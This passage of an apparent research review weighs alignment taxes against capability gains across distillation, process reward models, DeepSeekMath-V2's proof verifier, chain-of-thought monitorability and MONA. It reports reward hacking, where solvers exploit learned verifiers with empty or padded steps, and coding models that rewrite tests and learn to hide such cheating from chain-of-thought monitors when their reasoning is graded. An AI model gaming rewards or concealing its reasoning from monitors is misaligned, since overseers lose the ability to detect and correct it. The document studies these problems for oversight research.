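Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), the Berkeley researchers who fine-tuned a model on R1's reasoning, also tested which features of a solution a student model needs. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, they took 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, and damaged them in various ways. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and averaged each resulting model's accuracy over four mathematics tests.

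| Training solutions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7 |
| Correct and unchanged | 66.3 |
| The same number of solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |

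With 70% of the digits replaced, many of the calculations were nonsense, and a careful checker would have rejected them. The student still kept more than half of the gain from correct solutions (5.3 of 9.6 points). When trained on solutions with wrong answers, it kept two thirds of that gain.

The students probably learned little mathematics from these examples. They could already do arithmetic, and instead learned to try an approach, test it and go back if it failed. This would explain why random digits did so much less damage than shuffled steps, which removed the whole gain. It also fits another of Li and colleagues' findings, that a student could learn to reason this way by updating fewer than 5% of its parameters.

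The last row of the table is the most relevant to legibility. When Li and colleagues deleted all the reasoning, they were left with a correct final solution and a detailed step-by-step explanation, much like the copies that Sakana's teacher wrote when it trained without *D*. Students trained on these write-ups scored seven points lower than the starting model. Li and colleagues conclude that a student needs to see how a solver deals with errors and dead ends. DeepSeek similarly notes that solutions written by people often leave out the moments of reflection and checking. An editor would cut those same moments to make a proof easier to verify.

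The size of the drop may have another cause. A student trained only on final write-ups also learns to answer without working on the problem first, which would lower its accuracy however clear the write-ups were. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare two sets of solutions that contain the same amount of working but differ in readability.

### Reasoning that people rated as hard to follow

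Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people directly how readable the training material was. Their questions were about events that overlap in time, and a model could answer each one using one or two facts from a passage. For 3,798 training questions, they prepared four kinds of reasoning:

- R1's original reasoning, for questions it had answered correctly
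- summaries of that reasoning in under 100 words, by GPT-4o mini
- explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote after the fact
- short, verifiably correct reasoning that a program produced by extracting the relevant facts

They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of reasoning. R1's original reasoning produced the most accurate student for every model except Qwen3-8B. The program's reasoning was among the least helpful.

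People's ratings showed the opposite pattern. For each kind of reasoning, 25 participants read five examples and rated them on a scale of 1 to 5. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, they gave R1's reasoning 3.46 and the program's 4.84, with the summaries and explanations in between. They also found R1's reasoning about twice as mentally demanding as the program's.

This is good evidence that material people find clear can be poor training data for a model, but weaker evidence that clarity itself does harm. R1's reasoning was longer than the summaries and came from a stronger model than GPT-4o mini, and either difference could explain why it was better training data. The participants also rated how clear the reasoning seemed, but the study didn't test whether they could catch a mistake in it. A smooth explanation could get a high rating despite a hidden error,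 which is the problem OpenAI's sneaky prover was designed to expose.

### Rewriting solutions without changing the answer

Several studies from 2026 come closer to varying the form of a solution while keeping its answer fixed. *Compress-Distill* (2026) has a model shorten reasoning with a verified answer, adds the same answer back at the end, and compares students trained on the long and short versions. The researchers point out that the shortening model could merge two steps, skip a case or invent a number, and the answer would still be right. If the student then did worse, the cause might be a missing step or just an unfamiliar style, so they checked the shortened reasoning separately.

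*Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a teacher that rewrites the student's own draft. The teacher is instructed to remove unsupported claims and irrelevant details, and usually to produce three to seven numbered steps. The rewrite should be easier to check, but it also changes the content, particularly when the draft reached a wrong answer.

Developers don't always want others to copy their models by distillation, so some researchers want to make solutions less useful for training student models. *The Distillation Game* (2026), which studies such defences, describes altered reasoning that usually keeps the full logical structure of a solution but loses most of the hesitation, backtracking and repetition. A person would probably find the altered version clearer. If it also teaches a student model less, a developer could show customers readable reasoning without giving competitors much help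 in copying its model.

A solution's usefulness also depends on the student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests this by showing a student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the problem from there. Two correct solutions to the same problem can differ on this measure, and earlier research found that small models sometimes struggle to learn from the reasoning of much stronger ones. There may be no single best level of detail, since some students can fill in steps that others can't.

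Roytburg and colleagues, who measured legibility in a similar way, also looked at reasoning that led to wrong answers. Two weak models were more likely to reach the right answer from a wrong solution if it came from a model whose reasoning generally helped others. Some of those solutions may have been wrong only in their formatting. Unless that explains the result, it again suggests that a solution can help a reader continue the work even though a checker should reject it.

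The student's reasoning may also become less reliable as its answers improve. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), distillation raised a model's accuracy on 1,273 medical exam questions from 72.9% to 76.3%, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with a majority vote over 64 answers. But the share of its reasoning steps that contained errors, as judged by another model, rose by 16.1 percentage points. The teacher's reasoning contained fewer errors, so the student had become better at reaching the answer without learning to reason as soundly as its teacher. This is a serious problem for oversight, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice it.

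### Whether readable solutions teach people

If people can learn from a model's solutions, legibility might also help human researchers, including those who build AI systems. The experiments with human readers do not establish this, because they did not test whether people could solve new problems afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors only judged whether solutions were correct, and Bhambri and colleagues asked participants for ratings.

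A trial of how well explanations teach people would need to randomly assign them different explanations of the same solutions, then test them on new problems without the model's help. Results for models are a poor substitute, because the student models in these experiments trained on thousands of solutions and could already do most of the individual steps. A person who reads five solutions may learn more from a short, clear proof than from pages of false starts. The false starts could also teach more, since people too can learn from seeing how someone recovers from a mistake.

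### Legibility for a checker and usefulness for a learner

A model may not learn well from a solution that is easy to check. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on the final write-ups made student models worse, even though the write-ups were easy to check. Student models improved when trained on solutions full of random digits, which failed any reasonable check. Both a checker and a learner need the steps in a sensible order and can get lost if one is missing. But a checker also needs every error to be visible and prefers to skip the failed attempts, while a learner can tolerate many errors and seems to benefit from seeing how a solver recovers from a dead end.

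The accuracy lost in training for legibility is therefore almost no guide to how useful the solutions are as training material. They could be very useful, as with Sakana's teacher, whose own ability to solve problems hardly mattered. But there is also some evidence that short, polished proofs are of little use for this. A prediction that OpenAI's legible solutions would do little for distillation might well be right, but the 20-point tax would not be good grounds for it.

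A researcher could use Kim and Lee's system to test this by training one student model on the solver's original solutions and an identical one on the translator's proofs. If the second student did better on new problems, training for checkability would have produced better teaching material, even if it lowered the translator's own performance.

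## Verifiers built for oversight and used as training rewards

Verifiers are probably the by-product of oversight research most likely to raise capabilities. They can pick the best of many solutions without changing the model that generated them, and they can supply a reward for tasks that have no answer key.

Picking out correct solutions requires an accurate verifier. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 3% of its attempts. There is a 95% chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), and a perfect verifier would find it. A majority vote would probably fail, because some wrong answer is likely to occur more often than the right one. A verifier that accepted every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones would typically accept about three correct solutions and five wrong ones, so a random choice among them would be right only about 38% of the time.

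Using the verifier's score as a reward is harder still. Best-of-n only selects among solutions the model would write anyway, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model to get higher scores. The model therefore tends to learn to produce solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly, which researchers call reward hacking. As a result, a verifier that works well for choosing answers can work badly for training.

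### Grading the steps of a solution

Process supervision rewards the steps of a solution instead of only the final answer. It is a useful case because researchers reported a negative alignment tax for it, meaning that it improved performance. If a positive tax were good evidence of low spillover into capabilities, one might expect a performance gain to be evidence of high spillover.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They had safety reasons for the comparison, as they expected process supervision to favour reasoning that people understand and to give a model less incentive to tamper with its feedback.

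The researchers used a language model with 70 billion parameters. Some solvers learned by imitating complete human solutions. Others started with only five worked examples and then trained on their own solutions that reached the right answer. The researchers also trained two verifiers. The outcome verifier learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The process verifier learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct, using 1,560 solutions in which human annotators had marked the first major mistake.

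For each test problem, a solver generated 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or using a verifier. They then measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with right answers, how often annotators found a mistake in the reasoning.

| Solver's training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers (%) | Flawed reasoning behind right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
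| Answer key | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Answer key | Outcome verifier | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Process verifier | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human solutions, then outcome verifier | Outcome verifier | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then process verifier | Process verifier | 12.9 | 3.8 |

When the researchers used the verifiers only to choose among the solver's answers, the process verifier scored 0.7 points higher than the outcome verifier, a difference of about nine of the 1,319 test problems. It scored 0.2 points lower when they also used the verifiers to train the solver. The loss in score, *T*, is therefore about zero.

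The solvers differed more in their reasoning, although those figures come from only 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the solver must find how many masks he uses in two days. A solver trained on the answer key correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two, a mistake an answer key can't catch because the final answer, 12, is right.

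A less expected result, and one more relevant to capabilities, is that the outcome verifier was a better training reward than the answer key it had learned from. Among solvers that had first learned from human solutions, those trained on the verifier's choices had an error rate of 31.2% when writing a single solution, compared with 35.0% for those trained on the answer key. The verifier also agreed with the human labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but with the labels it had been trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the final answer.

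Oversight researchers deserve only part of the credit for this, because the outcome verifier followed a design that Cobbe and colleagues had published in 2021 as a way to solve more mathematics problems.

### The claim of a negative tax

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a version of GPT-4, harder problems and much more human feedback. Contractors labelled each step of solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, as positive, negative or neutral until they reached the first mistake. This produced PRM800K, a public dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

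The researchers mostly gave the contractors solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier. Each almost certainly contained a mistake the verifier had missed. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

The verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these estimates is the solution's score. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 0.08.

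When the process verifier chose among its solutions, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. The researchers also tested the verifier on 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question. It chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote. *T* is therefore −9.1 points against the outcome verifier.

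The two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison with small models. They used the large process verifier instead of contractors to label solutions, then trained small verifiers on the same solutions with different kinds of labels. Process supervision produced better verifiers at every amount of data. The researchers attribute this to process labels showing where an error is. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a label of "wrong" alone gives a verifier little information.

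"Let's Verify Step by Step" concludes that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax" and expresses the hope that this will encourage developers to adopt it. It suggests that Uesato and colleagues found no clear advantage for process supervision because they had fewer process labels, since a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

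The result is convincing as a comparison between verifiers, but it leaves out the effort of labelling. A program can produce outcome labels for these problems with almost no human work, while the process labels took a great deal. In Leike's terms, process supervision had a negative performance tax and a positive development tax. Lightman and colleagues reply that the two kinds of labels would take similar work for tasks without an easily checked answer, because a person has to look for a solution's first mistake before calling it correct.

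The researchers deliberately left the solver unchanged, so the nine-point gain came from choosing better among existing solutions. They did not test whether the same verifier would work as a training reward.

### What later researchers kept

Other researchers quickly took up the method, mostly to improve mathematical reasoning, and these verifiers became known as process reward models. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) identifies the cost of human labels as the bottleneck and describes a series of attempts to automate labeling. One was Math-Shepherd, which estimates the value of a step by having a model finish the solution from that step many times. If six of eight completions reach the right answer, the estimate is 0.75. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) continued this work and presented the method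 as a way to improve performance.

Automating the labels removed much of what had made process supervision attractive for oversight. Lightman and colleagues wanted to reward reasoning that people endorse, but Math-Shepherd labels a step by whether it tends to lead to the right answer, regardless of what a person would think of it. Uesato and colleagues had already observed that someone can judge individual steps by their eventual outcomes. The version of process supervision that spread most easily still scored each step, but often without human judgement, so it was closer to outcome supervision than its name suggests.

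Researchers also kept using PRM800K as training data. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for written proofs with the help of the proof-checking language Lean, and compares it with the same small model trained on PRM800K. Published data can therefore still contribute to research after the original verifier is obsolete.

### Why DeepSeek did not use process rewards for R1

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

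- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models may label steps poorly, and people can't label enough of them.
- A solver trained on a learned process reward will inevitably exploit its mistakes, and retraining the verifier to fix them takes more computation and complicates the training.

DeepSeek also doubted outcome verifiers, and avoided every kind of learned reward for reasoning tasks. It relied instead on programs that compared mathematical answers with a key or ran code against tests. It found that a language model could reliably compare a short answer with a known correct one, though this doesn't work well for long or open-ended writing.

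*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how R1 developed, reports that DeepSeek also failed to make progress with a form of search guided by a learned value model. DeepSeek found the value model hard to train. Such a model estimates how promising a partial solution is, which is much like verifying its steps.

DeepSeek used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, where it had no answer key. It added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

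This evidence suggests that process supervision affected leading reasoning models less than one would expect from its negative tax. R1-Zero improved greatly without it. But one company's experience doesn't settle the matter, because DeepSeek warned that its failures did not show that the method couldn't work, and other leading developers have published less about their training.

The two results are compatible because Lightman and colleagues tested their verifier only for choosing solutions, while DeepSeek needed one that would stay reliable when used as a training reward.

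### Process reward models since R1

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025 and 2026. *VeriGate* (2026) says that process reward models help a solver learn which steps led to success, but that relying on them as the main reward is problematic. In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), a verifier trained on about 1.1 million automatically labelled examples helped to choose among answers to problems with images, but using step scores directly as a training reward tended to fail. The researchers made progress only after they combined the scores with a reward for the outcome.

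In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a solver trained on a verifier's scores for each step learned to give empty or meaningless responses that scored highly. The researchers then trained another verifier on the same PRM800K solutions, but with labels from a model that had learned without human labels. The empty responses disappeared, but the solver began to write its whole solution as one long step. This probably left the verifier only one judgement to make, and so fewer chances to give a low score.

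Models can also exploit such a verifier by adding wordy steps that contribute nothing. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) finds process reward models more vulnerable to this than outcome reward models that rely on known answers, because a solver can earn credit for those steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that a learned verifier brings back, at the step level, the flaws that developers had avoided by checking final answers with a program. It proposes also using programs to check steps whose structure allows it.

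Some methods are meant to make the verifier more reliable. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains verifiers without known answers by spending more computation on verification, and one version writes a justification before judging each step. *LeanPRM* rewards a verifier for both the share of correct steps it labels correct and the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect. A verifier therefore can't do well by giving every step the same label when a proof contains both kinds. OpenAI's prover-verifier game required completeness and soundness for the same reason.

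It can also be hard to tell how much of a solver's improvement comes from the verifier. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* mentions earlier experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even when their rewards were random or incorrect, while Llama and OLMo models did not. If a Qwen model gets better at mathematics after training on a new verifier's scores, the training may only have brought out abilities the model already had. Many experiments in this field use Qwen models, so a control with random rewards would make their results more convincing.

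### The debate about negative alignment taxes

Supporters of the broader view that alignment methods can raise performance drew on the results for process supervision. In 2024, they argued that competition was already driving companies toward more capable AI, regardless of what safety researchers wanted, so the best alignment methods would be those that developers had to adopt to remain competitive. They gave human feedback training and process supervision as early examples, though probably not the best possible ones.

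Their main evidence for process supervision was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It was better than earlier models at many-step problems and more often resisted attempts to make it break its rules. But a critic pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents using process supervision for o1. The example became weaker a few months later, when R1, which was trained without process supervision, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for o1. Process supervision was therefore not necessary to reach that level.

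Another critic separated three things that people might mean by an alignment tax:

- the extra difficulty of building the closest safe form of transformative AI, compared with the closest dangerous form
- the expected extra difficulty of building transformative AI if it has to be safe, compared with building whichever form is likely
- the average amount by which effort spent on alignment reduces the capability or usefulness of AI

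Alignment research could raise capabilities on average while safe AI remained harder to build than dangerous AI. Suppose a dangerous system is ten years away and a safe one twelve, and a new verifier brings both forward by a year. AI has become more capable, but the safe system still arrives two years after the dangerous one, and people have a year less to prepare. The critic therefore thought it much too hasty to call a negative tax good news. The supporters accepted the distinction and answered that they welcomed capability gains from alignment research only when the methods would draw developers towards safer systems.

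Another objection was that a company gives something up by choosing an alignment method, even one that improves its models, if another method would improve them more cheaply. This objection fits process supervision well. Lightman and colleagues' verifier did better than an outcome verifier, but a developer with limited money might have gained more from extra reinforcement learning with an answer key.

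Another possibility raised in the debate is that a method can help or hurt performance depending on how a developer uses it. One participant considered a system that reviews an AI agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. Checking whether a plan will work may raise performance, while also checking whether it is ethical takes slightly longer. Both reviews need almost the same software, so research on the slower version could help someone build the faster one. Someone who measured only the slower version would find a small tax and miss this possible contribution to capabilities.

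### Training a model to write proofs

DeepSeek had advised caution about learned rewards, but ten months later it published a system that depended on one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. An answer key doesn't help much with this, because many proofs have no numerical answer, and a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. They also found that models trained on final answers judged proofs poorly and often accepted ones with obvious flaws.

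They began with 17,503 competition problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or missing details, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The training then had several parts:

1. A verifier learned to read a proof, list its problems and give it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, provided it used the required format.
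2. Experts scored some of the verifier's written analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to do the same. It judges whether the listed problems are real and justify the score.
3. The researchers continued training the verifier, and multiplied its reward by the meta-verifier's score.
4. A generator learned to write proofs, with the verifier's score as part of its reward. It also had to assess its own proof in the same way as the verifier.

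Without the meta-verifier, a verifier could correctly give a proof a score of 0, cite a nonexistent problem to explain it, and still receive the full reward for its score. Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. However, the meta-verifier itself produced those ratings, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them, so the true improvement may have been smaller.

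The generator needed training in self-assessment because it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Let *s* be the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ the score that the generator gives itself, and *m* the quality of its self-assessment. If the response has the right format, the reward is:

*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24*m*(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)

The table shows the highest reward that the generator can get in several cases, with *m* equal to 1.

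| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets some reward for admitting that its proof has failed, but always less than for writing a correct one, so its best strategy is to find and fix flaws before submitting the proof. This reward is useful for oversight, since people want models to report their own mistakes, and it also makes the generator better at mathematics.

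As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers automated the labelling of these examples too. They had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any problems it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human ones.

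### How well the proof system worked

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues had the final model write 64 proofs of each problem and analyse each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses per problem before any revision. The model then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses.

Experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit for another. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

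The system also did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems when each model wrote its proofs without revision. That comparison is less reliable because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and only DeepSeek's generator had been trained to score well on that verifier.

The experts' grades are strong evidence that a learned verifier can support training on a task without an answer key. But the researchers report no equivalent system trained without the verifier, so the grades don't show how much it added. Other methods had also produced similar results. According to Shao and colleagues, Seed-Prover had solved five of the same six olympiad problems by writing formal proofs that a program could check, and a Google system had already reached gold-medal level in ordinary language. Any estimate of *S*, the spillover, for this kind of verifier has to account for those alternatives.

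DeepSeek's design also addresses the company's earlier objections to process reward models. The verifier scores a whole proof, so nobody has to define a step. Regular retraining with automatic labels helps the verifier keep up with the generator, and the meta-verifier reduces the verifier's reward for inventing problems. DeepSeek accepted the extra computation and complexity that it had wanted to avoid with R1, presumably because it had no simpler reward for proofs.

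### Similarities to the prover-verifier game

The system resembles OpenAI's prover-verifier game, though the details differ considerably. In both, researchers use a verifier's scores to train a solver, and retrain the verifier on the solver's new mistakes.

| Part | OpenAI's game | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Solutions that people can check | Better proofs |
| Tasks | School problems with known answers | Competition problems that require a proof |
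| Source of the verifier's labels | Answer key | Experts, then repeated automatic checks |
| Size of the verifier | Much smaller than the solver | Same size, and finally the same model |
| What the verifier produces | A score | A written analysis and a score |
| Source of misleading solutions | A sneaky prover that writes them deliberately | The generator's ordinary mistakes |
| Test of the verifier | New provers trained to fool it | A meta-verifier and comparison with experts |
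| Solver's assessment of itself | None | Part of the reward |
| Test of legibility | Timed judgements by contractors | None |

The difference in size between the verifiers matters most for oversight. OpenAI used a small verifier to stand in for human judges, while DeepSeek needed an accurate judge and had no reason to make it weak. If a verifier is as capable as the model that wrote a proof, it could accept the proof even when most people would find it too hard to check.

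*DeepSeekMath-V2* doesn't cite the prover-verifier game or the studies by Uesato and Lightman and their colleagues. It presents verification as a way around the limits of rewards for final answers, and points to the Google system as proof that models could judge complex arguments. DeepSeek knew of the research on process supervision, because its R1 paper, which Shao also co-wrote, cites both studies. Some influence is therefore plausible, but the design of *DeepSeekMath-V2* could just as easily have come from the need to grade proofs.

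There seems to be no public evidence that any leading laboratory uses a verifier descended from the legibility research as a training reward. Chen and colleagues' critic, *SPC*, is still the clearest acknowledged descendant, but they used it to guide solvers, not to train them. Press reports in 2025 described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI, a language model that researches and grades another model's answers. The technical details were unclear, so the reports help little in tracing its origins.

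DeepSeek's system also has no measured alignment tax, so we can't infer anything from one. Missing steps make a proof worse, and DeepSeek's scoring rules penalise them, so a model can't do well at this task without making its reasoning at least somewhat checkable. The 20-point tax from OpenAI's game is a poor guide here because it depended on an answer key that could reward solutions nobody could follow.

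## Leaving the chain of thought unoptimized and limiting planning

Some oversight methods withhold part of the training, so they leave other developers little to reuse. A developer may decide not to reward a model for how its reasoning looks, or not to reward an early action for its later effects. The model may then do worse because its training was less intensive or used a narrower signal. If a tax is ever good evidence that a method adds little to AI capabilities, it should be for methods like these.

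### Why developers avoid grading the reasoning

Reasoning models often write in their chain of thought what they are about to do, even when they are about to cheat. Developers can have another model, called a monitor, read the chain of thought and report signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought is substantially more effective in almost every setting than monitoring only actions and answers.

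A model's reasoning is informative partly because nobody has trained it to look good. When the reward depends only on the result, training favours whatever reasoning helps to get that result. Suppose a coding model writes that it can't fix a bug and will change the test instead, and a grader lowers its reward for writing this. The model can recover the reward either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, which a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss.

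A developer who leaves the chain of thought unoptimized gives up process supervision of the reasoning and rewards like the one DeepSeek used to keep R1's reasoning in one language. Shorter reasoning is cheaper to run, but even pressure to be brief may do harm. OpenAI warns that limits on time or tokens encourage a model to reason less.

The rule may also restrict how developers build models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, points out that some models reason in streams of numbers instead of words, which limits what a monitor can see however the developer trains them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used looped Transformers in GPT-6 Astra. This design passes information through the same layers several times and is reportedly more efficient. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could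 no longer follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. A developer that kept to such a standard might have to pass up an efficient design that its competitors use. The lost efficiency could be large, but it wouldn't appear in a comparison of two models with the same architecture.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

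OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It depends on both the monitor and the model. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention: the researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
- Process: experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
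- Outcome property: the researchers can reliably measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

OpenAI plots a score called G-mean². By the usual definition, this is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

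Most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, although scores were very low on one test of whether a monitor could recognise reasoning about flattering the user. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning increased monitorability early on and did not meaningfully reduce it later. So in late 2025, developers did not seem to need to cut training short to keep the reasoning informative. OpenAI acknowledged that two runs can't show what happens at larger scales.

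### The monitorability tax

OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold. It trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A large model does more computation inside the network for each token, so it needs to write down less of its reasoning.

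The small model needs more computation in total, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI also uses the term for the small model's slightly lower score when the large model is allowed the same amount of computation. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a figure for either tax, but a made-up example shows how they are related. The example assumes that computation is proportional to a model's size times the number of tokens it writes.

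| Option | Parameters | Tokens of reasoning | Relative computation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 100 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 70 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 25 billion | 10,000 | 2.5 | 70 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 100 billion | 2,500 | 2.5 | 72 |

In Leike's terms, the small model's tax is 150% because it needs two and a half times the computation to reach the same score. At equal computation, the tax *T* is two points.

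OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was noticeably off the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tradeoff might look different on other work. The comparison leaves out waiting time, which matters to a customer when the model generates 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation used by the models it covers. This figure includes inspecting the network's internal activity and the model's use of tools, as well as reading its chain of thought. It doesn't measure any loss of ability in the monitored model.

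### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that monitorability decreased relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, a safety document, which describes the decrease as substantial and present at most output lengths. Shorter outputs alone therefore don't seem to explain the decrease.

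OpenAI stresses that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from adversarial tests, but the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a system card passage in which the standard evaluations also show a decline.

OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, yet despite a decline in monitorability it released Astra, which it describes as the most capable model it has broadly deployed. This fits the premise that developers give up a safety property when keeping it would reduce performance. But it supports the premise only weakly, because the cause of the decline isn't clear and a more monitorable Astra might have been just as capable. OpenAI also judged Astra to be better aligned than Sol, which would have made the decline easier to accept.

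Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the accompanying guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's chain of thought. OpenAI has disclosed that graders saw the chain of thought in some of the training of its own recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

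Those accidents could help to measure how much ability developers give up by leaving the reasoning ungraded. If a developer trained the same model twice, with and without the reasoning visible to the graders, any difference in ability would directly estimate *T*. The monitorability tax doesn't estimate *T*, because it compares models of different sizes.

### How MONA limits planning

When an AI agent works on a task over many steps, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each step partly for what happens afterwards. The agent can therefore learn a long strategy that earns a high reward in a way nobody intended. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*) to prevent this even when the overseer can't recognise the strategy as bad.

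Let *r*_i be the immediate reward for step *i* of a task with *n* steps, and let *A*_i be the overseer's prediction of how much that step will help with the rest of the task. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, training favours the actions that maximise:

- in ordinary reinforcement learning, *r*_i + *r*_(i+1) + … + *r*_n
- in MONA, *r*_i + *A*_i

With MONA, an agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that seem useful to the overseer. If the overseer can't see why an action would be useful, the agent gets no extra reward when it helps ten steps later. The overseer must predict whether an action will be useful without seeing how it turns out. In one experiment, the researchers instead based approval on how a frozen model went on to complete the task, and the unwanted strategy came back.

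MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A coding agent could still write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns the right output for each one.

### A model that writes its own tests

One experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on simple programming problems. The model wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of Gemini rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The model's reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed and, with a tenth of the weight, on the rating of the tests.

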